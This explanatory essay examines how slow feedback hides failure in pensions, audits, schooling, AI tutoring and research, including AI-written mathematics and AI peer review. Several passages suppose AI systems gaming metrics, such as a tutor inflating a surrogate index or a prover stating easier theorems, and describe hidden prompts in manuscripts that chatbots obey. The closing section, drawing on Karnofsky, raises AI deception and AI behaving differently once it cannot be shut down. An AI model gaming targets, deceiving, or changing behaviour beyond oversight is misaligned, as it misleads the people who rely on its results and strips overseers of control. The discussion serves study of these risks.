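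Short sellers sometimes spot a failing company well before it collapses. The investor Jim Chanos began betting against Enron in late 2000, about a year before it went bankrupt. Short sellers published accusations against the German payments company Wirecard in 2016, but in 2019 the German regulator temporarily banned new bets against its shares. Wirecard did not collapse until June 2020, when its auditors could not find €1.9 billion that it claimed to have in the bank.

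Long-dated promises are harder for a market to judge. GE's shares dropped on news of its 2018 charge (Fortune, *GE Shares Dive on $6.2 Billion Charge for Problems in Its Finance*, 2018), so investors had not fully allowed for losses on policies that were at least ten years old. In 2019 an investigator working with a short seller alleged that GE would need another $29 billion for the same policies, which GE denied. The share price could respond within minutes, but traders couldn't tell whether the allegation was true, because they knew no more than anyone else about how many of these policyholders would need a nursing home in 2035. And if Dyck, Morse and Zingales are right, most frauds at listed companies escape notice even with short sellers looking.

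Many long-term financial promises have no market. Investors can't short a state's pension plan, and the state's bonds reflect its pensions only indirectly. Customers can't resell a long-term care policy, and Madoff's fund had no shares to short. Britain has the nearest thing to a market price for pensions. Insurers there offer to take over a company's pension promises for a fee, and trustees must obtain an estimate of that fee at least every three years. An insurer's price is better evidence than the fund's own valuation, because an insurer that charges too little loses its own money. But long-term care insurers, and GE when it took over their risks, also had their own money at stake and still charged too little.

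### AI in reserving, investment and audit

So far, financial firms report the clearest gains from AI on tasks they can check quickly. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said in 2025 that AI was saving it about $100 million a year in trading costs. The fund can compare the price it paid with the market price on the same day. It is much harder to learn whether an AI system chooses good investments for the next thirty years, for the same reasons that a 7% assumption is hard to test.

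An AI system could also improve a fund's figures without improving its prospects. If trustees judged the system by the funded ratio and discounted liabilities at the expected return on the fund's assets, it could raise the ratio at once by recommending riskier assets, without falsifying anything. The trustees could defend each purchase. Discounting liabilities at bond yields would prevent the system from raising the ratio this way.

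In auditing, AI might expose fraud sooner. ACFE found that frauds exposed by automated monitoring had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 18 months for those exposed by external auditors. The comparison is not a fair test, since software may mostly catch simpler frauds. AI could also remove some of the chance events that expose fraud. ACFE lists refusing to take holidays as a warning sign, presumably because a colleague who fills in may discover the scheme. If an AI agent kept the accounts, it would take no holidays, so no colleague would fill in for it.

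In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve and use automated tools, including AI, and found that none of them formally monitored the tools' effect on audit quality. Audit quality is hard to measure because a missed fraud may not surface for years. In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, an EU supervisor, told insurers to keep records of their AI systems, be able to explain the results and keep people in charge of the systems. Those rules would help investigators find out what went wrong with a reserve, but insurers would still have to wait as long for the claims that show whether it was adequate.

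### Profile

| | Pensions and long-term care insurance | Property and liability insurance | Company accounts and investment funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Two to five decades | One or two years for property; four to ten or more for liability | About a year for a typical detected fraud, two for false accounts; over 15 years for Madoff |
| Comparable outcomes | Many thousands of customers, but all affected by the same markets and trends in health and lifespan | Thousands of claims a year for a large insurer; fewer and larger ones in liability | Daily prices for listed assets; few large frauds |
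| Ambiguity | High, since poor returns or longer lives can look like bad luck | Low for property; high for liability, where court awards and the speed of payment change | High for poor returns; low once somebody checks whether the assets exist |
| Independence of the record | High for payments and market returns; low for funded ratios and reserves, which rest on the fund's or insurer's own assumptions | High for payments made; lower for estimates of open claims | High for clearing houses and banks; low where the fund writes its own statements |

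## Education

Parents and governments hope that schooling will help children decades later, but schools have to judge their work much sooner. A teacher can see during a lesson whether a pupil solves a problem, and an exam weeks or months later shows what the pupil can do alone. It may take twenty years or more to learn whether the schooling led to a better job, so a change in teaching that doubled long-term unemployment among school leavers could go unnoticed for at least that long. Good results in lessons do not guarantee good exam results, and neither guarantees much about adult life.

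### Better practice, worse exams

A large high school in Turkey tested AI tutors in mathematics lessons in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report the results for nearly a thousand pupils in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. The details below come from an earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers randomly assigned each class one of three kinds of help during practice. Some classes had only textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct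 solutions, a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Average practice mark | Average exam mark, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks, but its pupils did no better in the exam than pupils who had only books. The practice marks were misleading because the chatbot had done part of the work they were supposed to measure. This became clear in the exam, which took place in the same session.

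Pupils with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done much better in the exam than they had. A school that surveyed its pupils would therefore have received favourable answers about both tools.

Wrong answers from the chatbot were probably not the main cause of the pupils' lower exam scores. When the researchers sent GPT Base the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes on a practice problem did little further harm to scores on the matching exam question. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the chatbot as a crutch and skipped the thinking that would have prepared them for the exam. The exam followed the practice immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the loss lasted. It also involved only one school and a model from 2023.

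### What newer trials found

Several trials from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable to AI. *StudentBench* (2026) gave students an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools, and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. The AI tutors never saw the final test and were told not to speculate about its questions, so they could not coach students for it.

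*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the education company Eedi in which 165 pupils at five British secondary schools did at least as well with an AI tutor as with human tutors. Expert tutors checked every AI message before it was sent and approved 76.4% with at most a tiny edit. The result therefore applies to AI under close supervision, which costs far more than AI alone.

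A larger British trial, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), compared an AI platform called Medly with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science exams, taken at about 16. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks in the final test and the comparison group 11.39. But 27.7% of the Medly group and 33.2% of the comparison group never took that test. Medly's true effect is larger than the gap in marks if the comparison group lost mainly weaker pupils, and smaller if it lost mainly stronger ones.

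Few trials test students again after a delay. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did so with 211 American undergraduates, who had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI for this scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test they took without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

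How the students used AI seemed to matter. Those who had it write for them produced much better first essays than students without AI, but the advantage had vanished a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. Students who asked AI to explain things gained little on the first essay but kept more of their gain on the tests. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because the students chose how to use AI and the groups were small. But it agrees with the Turkish result and with a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues, described by Contractor and Reyes. In that study, AI raised homework marks and lowered exam results, mainly among students whose quick, high-scoring homework suggested that AI had done it.

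*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials, which taught Python programming at ten high schools in Taipei for five months. All the students had the same AI tutor. For half of them, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem based on their conversations with the tutor and their attempts at earlier problems. The rest worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 56th percentile. This is evidence for adapting the difficulty of problems to each student, but because every student had the tutor, the trial can't show whether they learned more with it than they would have without one. The Hechinger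 Report notes that the students had volunteered, and that beginners gained more than those who already knew some Python.

Chung and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ChatGPT and learning and found that 31 lasted eight weeks or less. The evidence on AI tutors therefore gives a fairly good picture of how pupils do in lessons and some indication of how they do in exams, but no trial has had time to follow pupils into work.

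### When the state test and the national test disagreed

Exam results can also mislead without any AI. In the 1990s, Texas rewarded or penalised schools based on their pupils' scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Scores rose rapidly, and politicians across the United States looked to Texas as a model.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked these gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in each state. NAEP does not report results for individual schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. If Texan children had become so much better at reading and mathematics, their NAEP scores should have risen about as fast.

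Klein and colleagues found that Texan fourth-graders improved more than the national average in mathematics on NAEP, a national test, but by less than they did on the TAAS, the state test. Texan eighth-graders did not improve more than the national average on NAEP. The results differed even more on inequality. The gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils was shrinking fast on the TAAS, but on NAEP it was larger and growing slightly. A Texan official who saw only the state results would have believed that the policy was closing the gap.

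Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, calls this score inflation and explains it by comparing a test to an opinion poll. A poll samples a thousand people, and it works because they resemble the other voters. A mathematics test similarly uses perhaps fifty questions to measure a whole year's work. A candidate who campaigned only to the people in the poll would do better in the poll but hardly any better in the election. In the same way, teaching only the tested material can raise scores without improving students' knowledge of the rest of the subject.

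Teachers can also inflate scores without cheating. If the state test always asks for the area of a rectangle and never of a triangle, a teacher can spend more time on rectangles. Scores rise and pupils do know more about rectangles, but the score becomes a poorer measure of their geometry as a whole. Teachers can also drill pupils in the test's usual wording or show them how to eliminate wrong answers. Koretz does not argue that all gains under pressure are false, since teachers may also work harder or teach better. The state test alone can't separate these causes, because all of them raise the score.

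Even with NAEP as a check, researchers still disagreed about Texas when the state's own test, the TAAS, was about ten years old. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how another team at Klein's research organisation, RAND, had celebrated the state's NAEP gains in the same year. Klein's team published its doubts two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested, because Texan children probably did learn more in some grades and subjects, but much less than the TAAS indicated.

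### Gains that reversed and gains that came back

An accurate test can also mislead about later outcomes. Tennessee has offered free pre-kindergarten, a year of school for four-year-olds, since 2005. Some sites had more applicants than places and chose children by lottery, which made a randomized trial possible. *Effects of a statewide pre-kindergarten program on children's achievement and behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 children from low-income families.

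At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who had attended were ahead. Brookings' *As many states look to expand pre-K programs* recounts what happened next:

| Age group | Children who attended, compared with those who did not |
|---|---|
| End of pre-kindergarten | Ahead on tests |
| End of kindergarten | No difference on tests |
| End of first grade | Teachers rated their work skills and preparation lower |
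| End of second and third grade | Behind on tests |

By sixth grade, the children who had attended were further behind than in any earlier year. Durkin and colleagues also found that they had more disciplinary trouble, worse attendance and a greater need for special education, but were no more likely to repeat a grade.

Nobody knows why children who attended Tennessee's state pre-kindergarten programme did worse than their peers. The researchers wondered whether the classes were too academic and put children off school later. About a third of the other children in the trial went to a different kind of preschool, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, so the trial did not compare pre-kindergarten with staying at home. The state's classes may have been worse than those other preschools. Dale Farran, one of the researchers, called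 the early findings "alarming", according to The Hechinger Report's *A state-funded pre-K program led to significantly negative effects for kids*. Those findings came out in 2015, ten years after the programme began. At its recent size of 18,500 children a year, the programme would enrol 185,000 in ten years. The findings contributed to a 2016 law meant to improve the classes.

An earlier experiment in the same state had the opposite pattern. From 1985, Project STAR randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to small or regular-sized classes between kindergarten and third grade. In 2011 the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues linked the pupils to their adult tax records and measured the quality of each pupil's class by the classmates' end-of-year test scores. Pupils from better classes scored higher at first but had lost most of that advantage by eighth grade, which looked like failure.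 At 27, however, they earned more than the others, and more of them had gone to college.

The researchers found a possible explanation in teachers' reports, which showed that pupils from better classes kept their advantage in effort, initiative and behaviour. If those habits helped them at work, the later tests did not measure a lasting benefit of the better classes. The evidence for small classes alone was weaker. Pupils in small classes were more likely to go to college, but the estimate for earnings was too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

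Cancelling every programme whose test gains faded would have ended good classes in Project STAR, while keeping every programme with early gains would have left Tennessee's pre-kindergarten unchanged. The Tennessee trial's sixth-grade results are not conclusive either, because the children are now only about 20, too young for their earnings to show much.

### Forecasting earnings from school results

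Researchers typically report a rise in test scores when people want to know whether the children will find better jobs, according to a World Bank blog post. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the long-term outcome without waiting for it. Like surrogate endpoints in drug trials, the method relies on early measures, but it combines several into one forecast.

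Suppose researchers want to know how a tutoring programme for eleven-year-olds will affect their earnings at 30. The method needs two sets of data. One comes from a new trial and shows who received the treatment and how participants did soon afterwards. The other comes from older records of people who were not in the trial, but whose early measures and late outcomes are both known.

1. In the older records, they calculate how earnings at 30 varied with test scores at eleven. Say each additional point in mathematics went with £80 more a year, and each additional point in reading with £50.
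2. They use these figures to forecast the earnings of every child in the trial from the child's own scores. This forecast is the surrogate index.
3. They compare the average forecast of the tutored children with that of the others.

If tutoring raised mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two, the estimated effect is

4 × £80 + 2 × £50 = £420 a year.

The answer is available as soon as the test results are, instead of nineteen years later. The £80 and £50 figures also replace the judgment people would otherwise make by instinct about how much each test matters.

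The estimate is right only if three assumptions hold. First, the trial must compare like with like, which random assignment ensures. Second, test scores must predict earnings in the same way for the trial's children as for those in the older records. This assumption, called comparability, would fail if employers came to value mathematics less than they did twenty years ago. The third and key assumption is surrogacy, Prentice's rule for drug trials. It requires that the programme affect earnings only through the early measures, so that children with equal scores have equal expected earnings with or without the tutoring.

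Surrogacy can fail in studies of class size. Athey and colleagues note that smaller classes may raise earnings through skills that standard tests don't fully capture, in which case an index built only from test scores would underestimate the benefit. Adding measures of behaviour should reduce the error, because the index would capture more of the ways a programme can work. But researchers can't test the assumptions with the two sets of data, since no child in them has both a known treatment and a known late outcome.

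Researchers can test the method where they already know the answer. Athey and colleagues used a 1980s Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients, which had been tested in a randomised trial with nine years of results. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set this result aside and built an index from records in three other places, using only what happened in the first six quarters.

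| Estimate of the effect on employment over nine years | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Actual result of the trial | 6.4 |
| Assuming that the average effect in the first six quarters would last | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index from one quarter | 1.1 |
| Surrogate index from six quarters | 6.1 |

Seven and a half years before the trial ended, the index from six quarters of data correctly forecast that much of the early gain would fade. The index from one quarter was much too low. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of indexes that have matched long-term results.

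Education is a harder case than job training. In job training, employment in the first six quarters is part of the outcome being forecast and closely resembles the rest of it, whereas a reading test at age 11 is very different from a salary at 30. Checking an index for earnings would also take about twenty years each time, so the library of checks would grow slowly.

### A tutor that aims at the index

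The surrogate index is more dangerous as a target than as a forecast. Suppose a school system trains an AI tutor to raise the index, and the tutor learns to drill pupils in the usual question formats. Mathematics scores rise by ten points, but only two of those points come from knowing more mathematics. The index forecasts an extra £800 a year in earnings, but if earnings depend on knowledge, the pupils will earn only £160 more.

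Surrogacy has failed because the same score now reflects different knowledge in the two groups. A drilled pupil who scores 70 knows as much as an ordinary pupil who scores 62, so a drilled pupil and an ordinary pupil with the same score have expected earnings £640 apart. Even a perfect randomised trial would not prevent this error. It would confirm that the tutor raised scores by ten points, but the error would arise when the researchers converted scores into earnings.

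A tutor could also break the assumption by neglecting whatever the index leaves out. If it replaced group projects with more test practice, and group projects had taught children to work with others, its pupils might earn less than other children with identical scores. The records would be accurate, but the older data can't show this effect because most of the children in them had both group projects and test practice.

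Athey and colleagues discuss a milder form of the problem in online advertising. Clicks may predict sales well when adverts are informative, but a misleading advert can attract clicks from people who will buy nothing. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, makes the forecast more reliable. They suggest that using several tests would likewise reduce teaching to the test. Using several measures works best when the treatment's designers were not trying to raise them. A system rewarded for every measure in the index has an incentive to find a shortcut to raising each one, and with millions of pupils it can try many.

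Athey and colleagues show that if surrogacy fails and earnings can take any value, the data can't rule out any size of effect, positive or negative. If the difference in expected earnings between treated and untreated children with the same scores is at most £640, the true effect must lie within £640 of the forecast, which in this example means between £160 and £1,440 a year. But justifying such a limit would require knowing how the tutor gets its results or waiting until the children are 30.

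Schools can at least check whether the scores are inflated. They could regularly give a random sample of pupils a different test that the tutor has never seen and is not rewarded for raising scores on, as NAEP did for Texas. That would reveal the drilling within a year. It would not reveal the effects of losing group projects unless it also measured cooperation. Otherwise, researchers would have to follow the tutor's pupils into work to find those effects, and by then the school would have replaced the tutor many times.

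### Profile

| | The lesson | The test | Adult life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Minutes, or a week if a teacher checks what pupils remember | Weeks to a year; several years for some national tests | Ten to thirty years |
| Comparable outcomes | Dozens of answers per pupil | Up to millions of pupils a year | Large numbers of leavers, but each year's group enters the same job market |
| Ambiguity | Low when pupils work alone; high when AI may have done the work | High when schools prepare for the test, since coaching and learning both raise scores | Very high, since family, health and the economy also affect earnings |
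| Independence of the record | High for a supervised exam; low for practice marks and homework | High for a national sample test; lower for tests on which schools' rewards depend | High for tax records, though few school systems link them to what pupils were taught |

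## Scientific research, including research on AI safety

Research has no single feedback latency because researchers check different kinds of claims in different ways. A computer can check a formal proof as soon as it is written, and a benchmark returns a score within hours. An experiment usually stands until another laboratory repeats it, which can take years. A theory about the cause of a disease may need decades of trials. AI systems now produce several of these kinds of work and, as Wei's verifier's law predicts, have advanced most where checking is quickest.

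### Proofs a machine can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Many came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel checks each proof using only a few basic axioms and rules of logic.

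The check is quick even when the proof is enormous. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's Claude model, and it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that no human could digest a proof of that length. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after checking four things:

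- The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is the one in Mathlib. Two separate comparison tools agreed on this.
- Several checkers, some by other programmers in other languages, accept the proof. A bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them.

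Translating a theorem into a formal language needs human judgment, and people often get it wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger public collection of 3,604 statements had received 511 corrections by October 2026, about one for every seven statements.

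If a statement is mistranslated, the kernel will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to state theorems in a slightly easier form, which would raise the count of proved theorems. Alpöge's proof was safe from this because other people had written the statement beforehand.

Lean also checks only the Lean version of an argument. For example, *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which is negative at *x* = 0, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so Lean verified the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

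Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, announced on 8 September. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. In one place the paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, and in another the code reaches a different estimate by a different argument. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. There is therefore stronger support for the theorem than for the paper that mathematicians would read to learn the method.

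### What the unchecked manuscripts need

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean proofs, according to company notes cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). A company representative estimated that about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the figure covers only what the company's own audit found in the first day, so it is a poor guide to how many errors remain. Errors can also spread, because some results in the release depend on others. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release,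 kept a scoreboard of these dependencies. In one group of nine manuscripts, it found Lean files for only four, and those files covered supporting lemmas.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Finding those errors takes specialists. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. If a specialist needed a month for each of the 360 or so unverified manuscripts, checking them all would take about 30 years of specialist work. Some may take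 longer because they are so badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

AI can do part of the refereeing. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026) describes OSVerify, a checker in which one AI agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real. Liu reports that it found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Liu works on tools of this kind and so has an interest in their success.

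A version of the checker built on a deliberately weak model rejected 62% of the wrong proofs of research-level problems while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. If 20 of 100 unverified proofs were wrong, it would reject about 12 of them, along with up to four correct ones. About eight of the 84 or more proofs it passed would still be wrong, or nearly one in ten. A stronger model should do better, but repeating a check with similar models adds less than it seems to. In another of Liu's examples, 12 rounds of checks by Claude and OpenAI models found nothing wrong with a draft proof in number theory, but OSVerify then found an error that affected three places.

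Mathematicians also take longer to accept and absorb a result than to confirm it. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted called the October release the beginning of human understanding of the work, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved two days after Alpöge's release. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026).

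Outsiders cannot check a proof while it is private. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct.

### Eighteen years for one paper

Laboratory science has no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof. In March 2006 *Nature* published a paper by Sylvain Lesné and Karen Ashe, of the University of Minnesota, and their colleagues. Many researchers already believed that a build-up of the protein amyloid-beta causes Alzheimer's disease. The team reported that they had isolated one form of it, Aβ*56, from the brains of forgetful mice, and that injecting it made young rats forgetful. The paper seemed to identify a specific substance that caused memory loss.

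| Event | Date | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* publishes the paper | March 2006 | |
| *Science* reports signs of image manipulation | July 2022 | 16 years 4 months |
| *Nature* retracts the paper | June 2024 | 18 years 3 months |

In 2021 a lawyer whose clients had shorted the stock of a company developing an experimental Alzheimer's drug asked Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, to examine research behind the drug. While doing so, Schrag came across Lesné's papers and noticed that some of the western blots, images in which proteins appear as dark bands, looked wrong. Some bands seemed to be copies of others. Independent image analysts and Alzheimer's researchers reviewed the findings and largely agreed with them, and the journalist Charles Piller then reported them in *Science*. Schrag needed only the published images, which had been in the journal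 since 2006.

Some other laboratories failed to reproduce the paper's findings, which could have exposed it. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, a leading supporter of the amyloid theory, wrote in 2008 that he could not find Aβ*56 in human tissue or fluids. But a different method, or a difference between mice and humans, could also explain the protein's absence. Researchers also have little reason to publish failed replications, so those that appeared looked like ordinary scientific noise.

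Other papers had cited the article about 2,500 times by the time it was retracted. How much damage it did is still disputed. Piller reported that US government funding for research on Alzheimer's and amyloid oligomers, small clumps of protein such as Aβ*56, grew from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. Critics think the paper helped revive a theory that was losing support and diverted money from other ideas. Defenders of the theory answer that its main evidence came earlier and from elsewhere, especially from families in which mutations affecting amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age. Few groups worked on Aβ*56 itself, and the antibodies that regulators have since approved were not designed to attack it.

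The defenders are right about the theory as a whole, and headlines claiming that the entire field rested on one fraud were wrong. But the $287 million covers many projects, and nobody can say how many would have gone ahead without the paper. Lesné was the only author who did not agree to the retraction. Ashe agreed but still maintains that the protein exists and impairs memory, and in 2024 her laboratory reported new experiments to support this.

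The amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease shows how long researchers can wait to learn whether a theory is right. Researchers proposed it in the early 1990s. Many drugs that removed amyloid failed to help patients, and supporters could explain each failure by saying that the drug was too weak or that treatment started too late. In 2022, a trial of about 1,800 people found that the antibody lecanemab slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. This was strong evidence that amyloid matters, but the difference from placebo was less than half a point on an 18-point scale, and doctors still disagree about whether patients would notice it.

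### How long errors usually last

In 2013 Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang published a study of 2,047 retracted papers, mostly biomedical, and found that journals had taken an average of 33 months to retract them. Fraudulent papers took longer, about 47 months. Papers published up to 2002 took an average of 50 months and later ones only 24, but this comparison makes the later retractions look faster than they were. A count made in 2012 includes a paper from 2010 only if a journal retracted it within about two years, so it misses slower retractions.

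Admitting an error does not guarantee a quick correction either. A *Lancet* journal retracted a paper on COVID-19 whose authors had asked for a correction nearly two years earlier, according to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025). Retraction Watch's database holds more than 66,000 retractions. These are a small fraction of the papers that journals have published, and nobody has searched the rest as closely as Schrag searched Lesné's.

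Most unreliable findings involve no fraud, and journals never retract them. Researchers have to repeat experiments to find out how common such findings are. In a project published in 2015, about 270 psychologists repeated 100 studies that leading journals had published in 2008. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. The effects in the repeats were on average about half as large as in the originals.

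A similar project in cancer biology took eight years. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 important papers and managed 50, from 23 papers. None of the original papers described its experiments fully enough for the team to repeat them without asking the authors for more details, and some authors did not help. Where the team could compare effect sizes, the new effects were typically 85% smaller. An experiment can fail to repeat for reasons such as a different batch of cells, so a single failure rarely shows that the original result was wrong, but dozens of failures are much harder to explain that way.

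Scientists may know more about which findings are reliable than the literature shows. When a team repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, other researchers bet beforehand on which would hold up. They expected about 63% to succeed, and 62% did. Such bets could give a warning years before anyone repeats an experiment, but they work only if the people betting have no stake in the answer.

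Even a sound finding takes a long time to reach patients. A much-quoted estimate from 2000, by the health researchers Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, is that it takes 17 years for 14% of original research to benefit patient care. In 2011 Zoë Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed 23 studies of such delays. Several had found a delay of about 17 years, but they measured it between different points, so the figure is a rough guide. Because of these delays, researchers often cannot see how a treatment works in ordinary practice until long after the trial that supported it.

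### AI as author and referee

Before any of these checks, a paper usually has to pass peer review, in which a few specialists read it and recommend whether to publish it. Papers written by AI can now sometimes pass. In 2025 the company Sakana AI, with the organisers' agreement, submitted three papers written entirely by AI to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it as arranged. Workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference, which Sakana judged would have rejected all three.

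AI also writes many of the reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI-written text, examined the submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference and their roughly 76,000 reviews. It classed 21% of the reviews and 1% of the papers as entirely AI-generated. The detector can make mistakes, and Pangram benefits from alarming figures, but conference organisers have reached similar conclusions by other means. According to an item in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), hidden prompts caught AI-written reviews at a conference. These prompts are instructions in the manuscript that a human reader will not see but a chatbot will obey, for example to use an odd phrase.

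Review scores were already a weak indicator of a paper's quality. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about a quarter of them. Seven years later two of the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, found no correlation between the accepted papers' review scores and how often other researchers had cited them. Citations are an imperfect indicator too, as the 2,500 for Lesné's paper show. If AI systems write both the papers and the reviews, the writing systems could learn what the reviewing systems score highly, and the scores would be even less informative.

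Kirgis and colleagues tried a stricter test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two questions are very few, and people who have spent months on a problem may favour their own approach to it. Still, these judges knew the problems better than an ordinary reviewer would, and somebody who knew less would have taken the working code and finished paper for success.

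### Why success in AI safety is hard to see

AI safety researchers try to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend, including systems much more capable than today's. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who has since joined Anthropic, wishes the field were more like car safety, where engineers can crash a car to learn fairly well what would happen on the road, and the worst case is a handful of accidents and a recall. The Daihatsu case suggests that even car safety is less straightforward than that, but the engineers there could at least have run an honest test. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Karnofsky, 2022) gives four reasons why AI safety researchers may not be able to run one.

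In "AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure," Holden Karnofsky names the first of four problems after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while appearing unusually clean. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used banned drugs throughout his career. Similarly, if developers change how they train an AI system and then catch it deceiving them less often, the system may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when somebody would catch it.

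The second reason is that an AI system may behave differently once it has enough power that its developers can no longer modify it or shut it down. Developers can observe the system before that point, but they cannot safely run the test they most need, which is to see what it does afterward.

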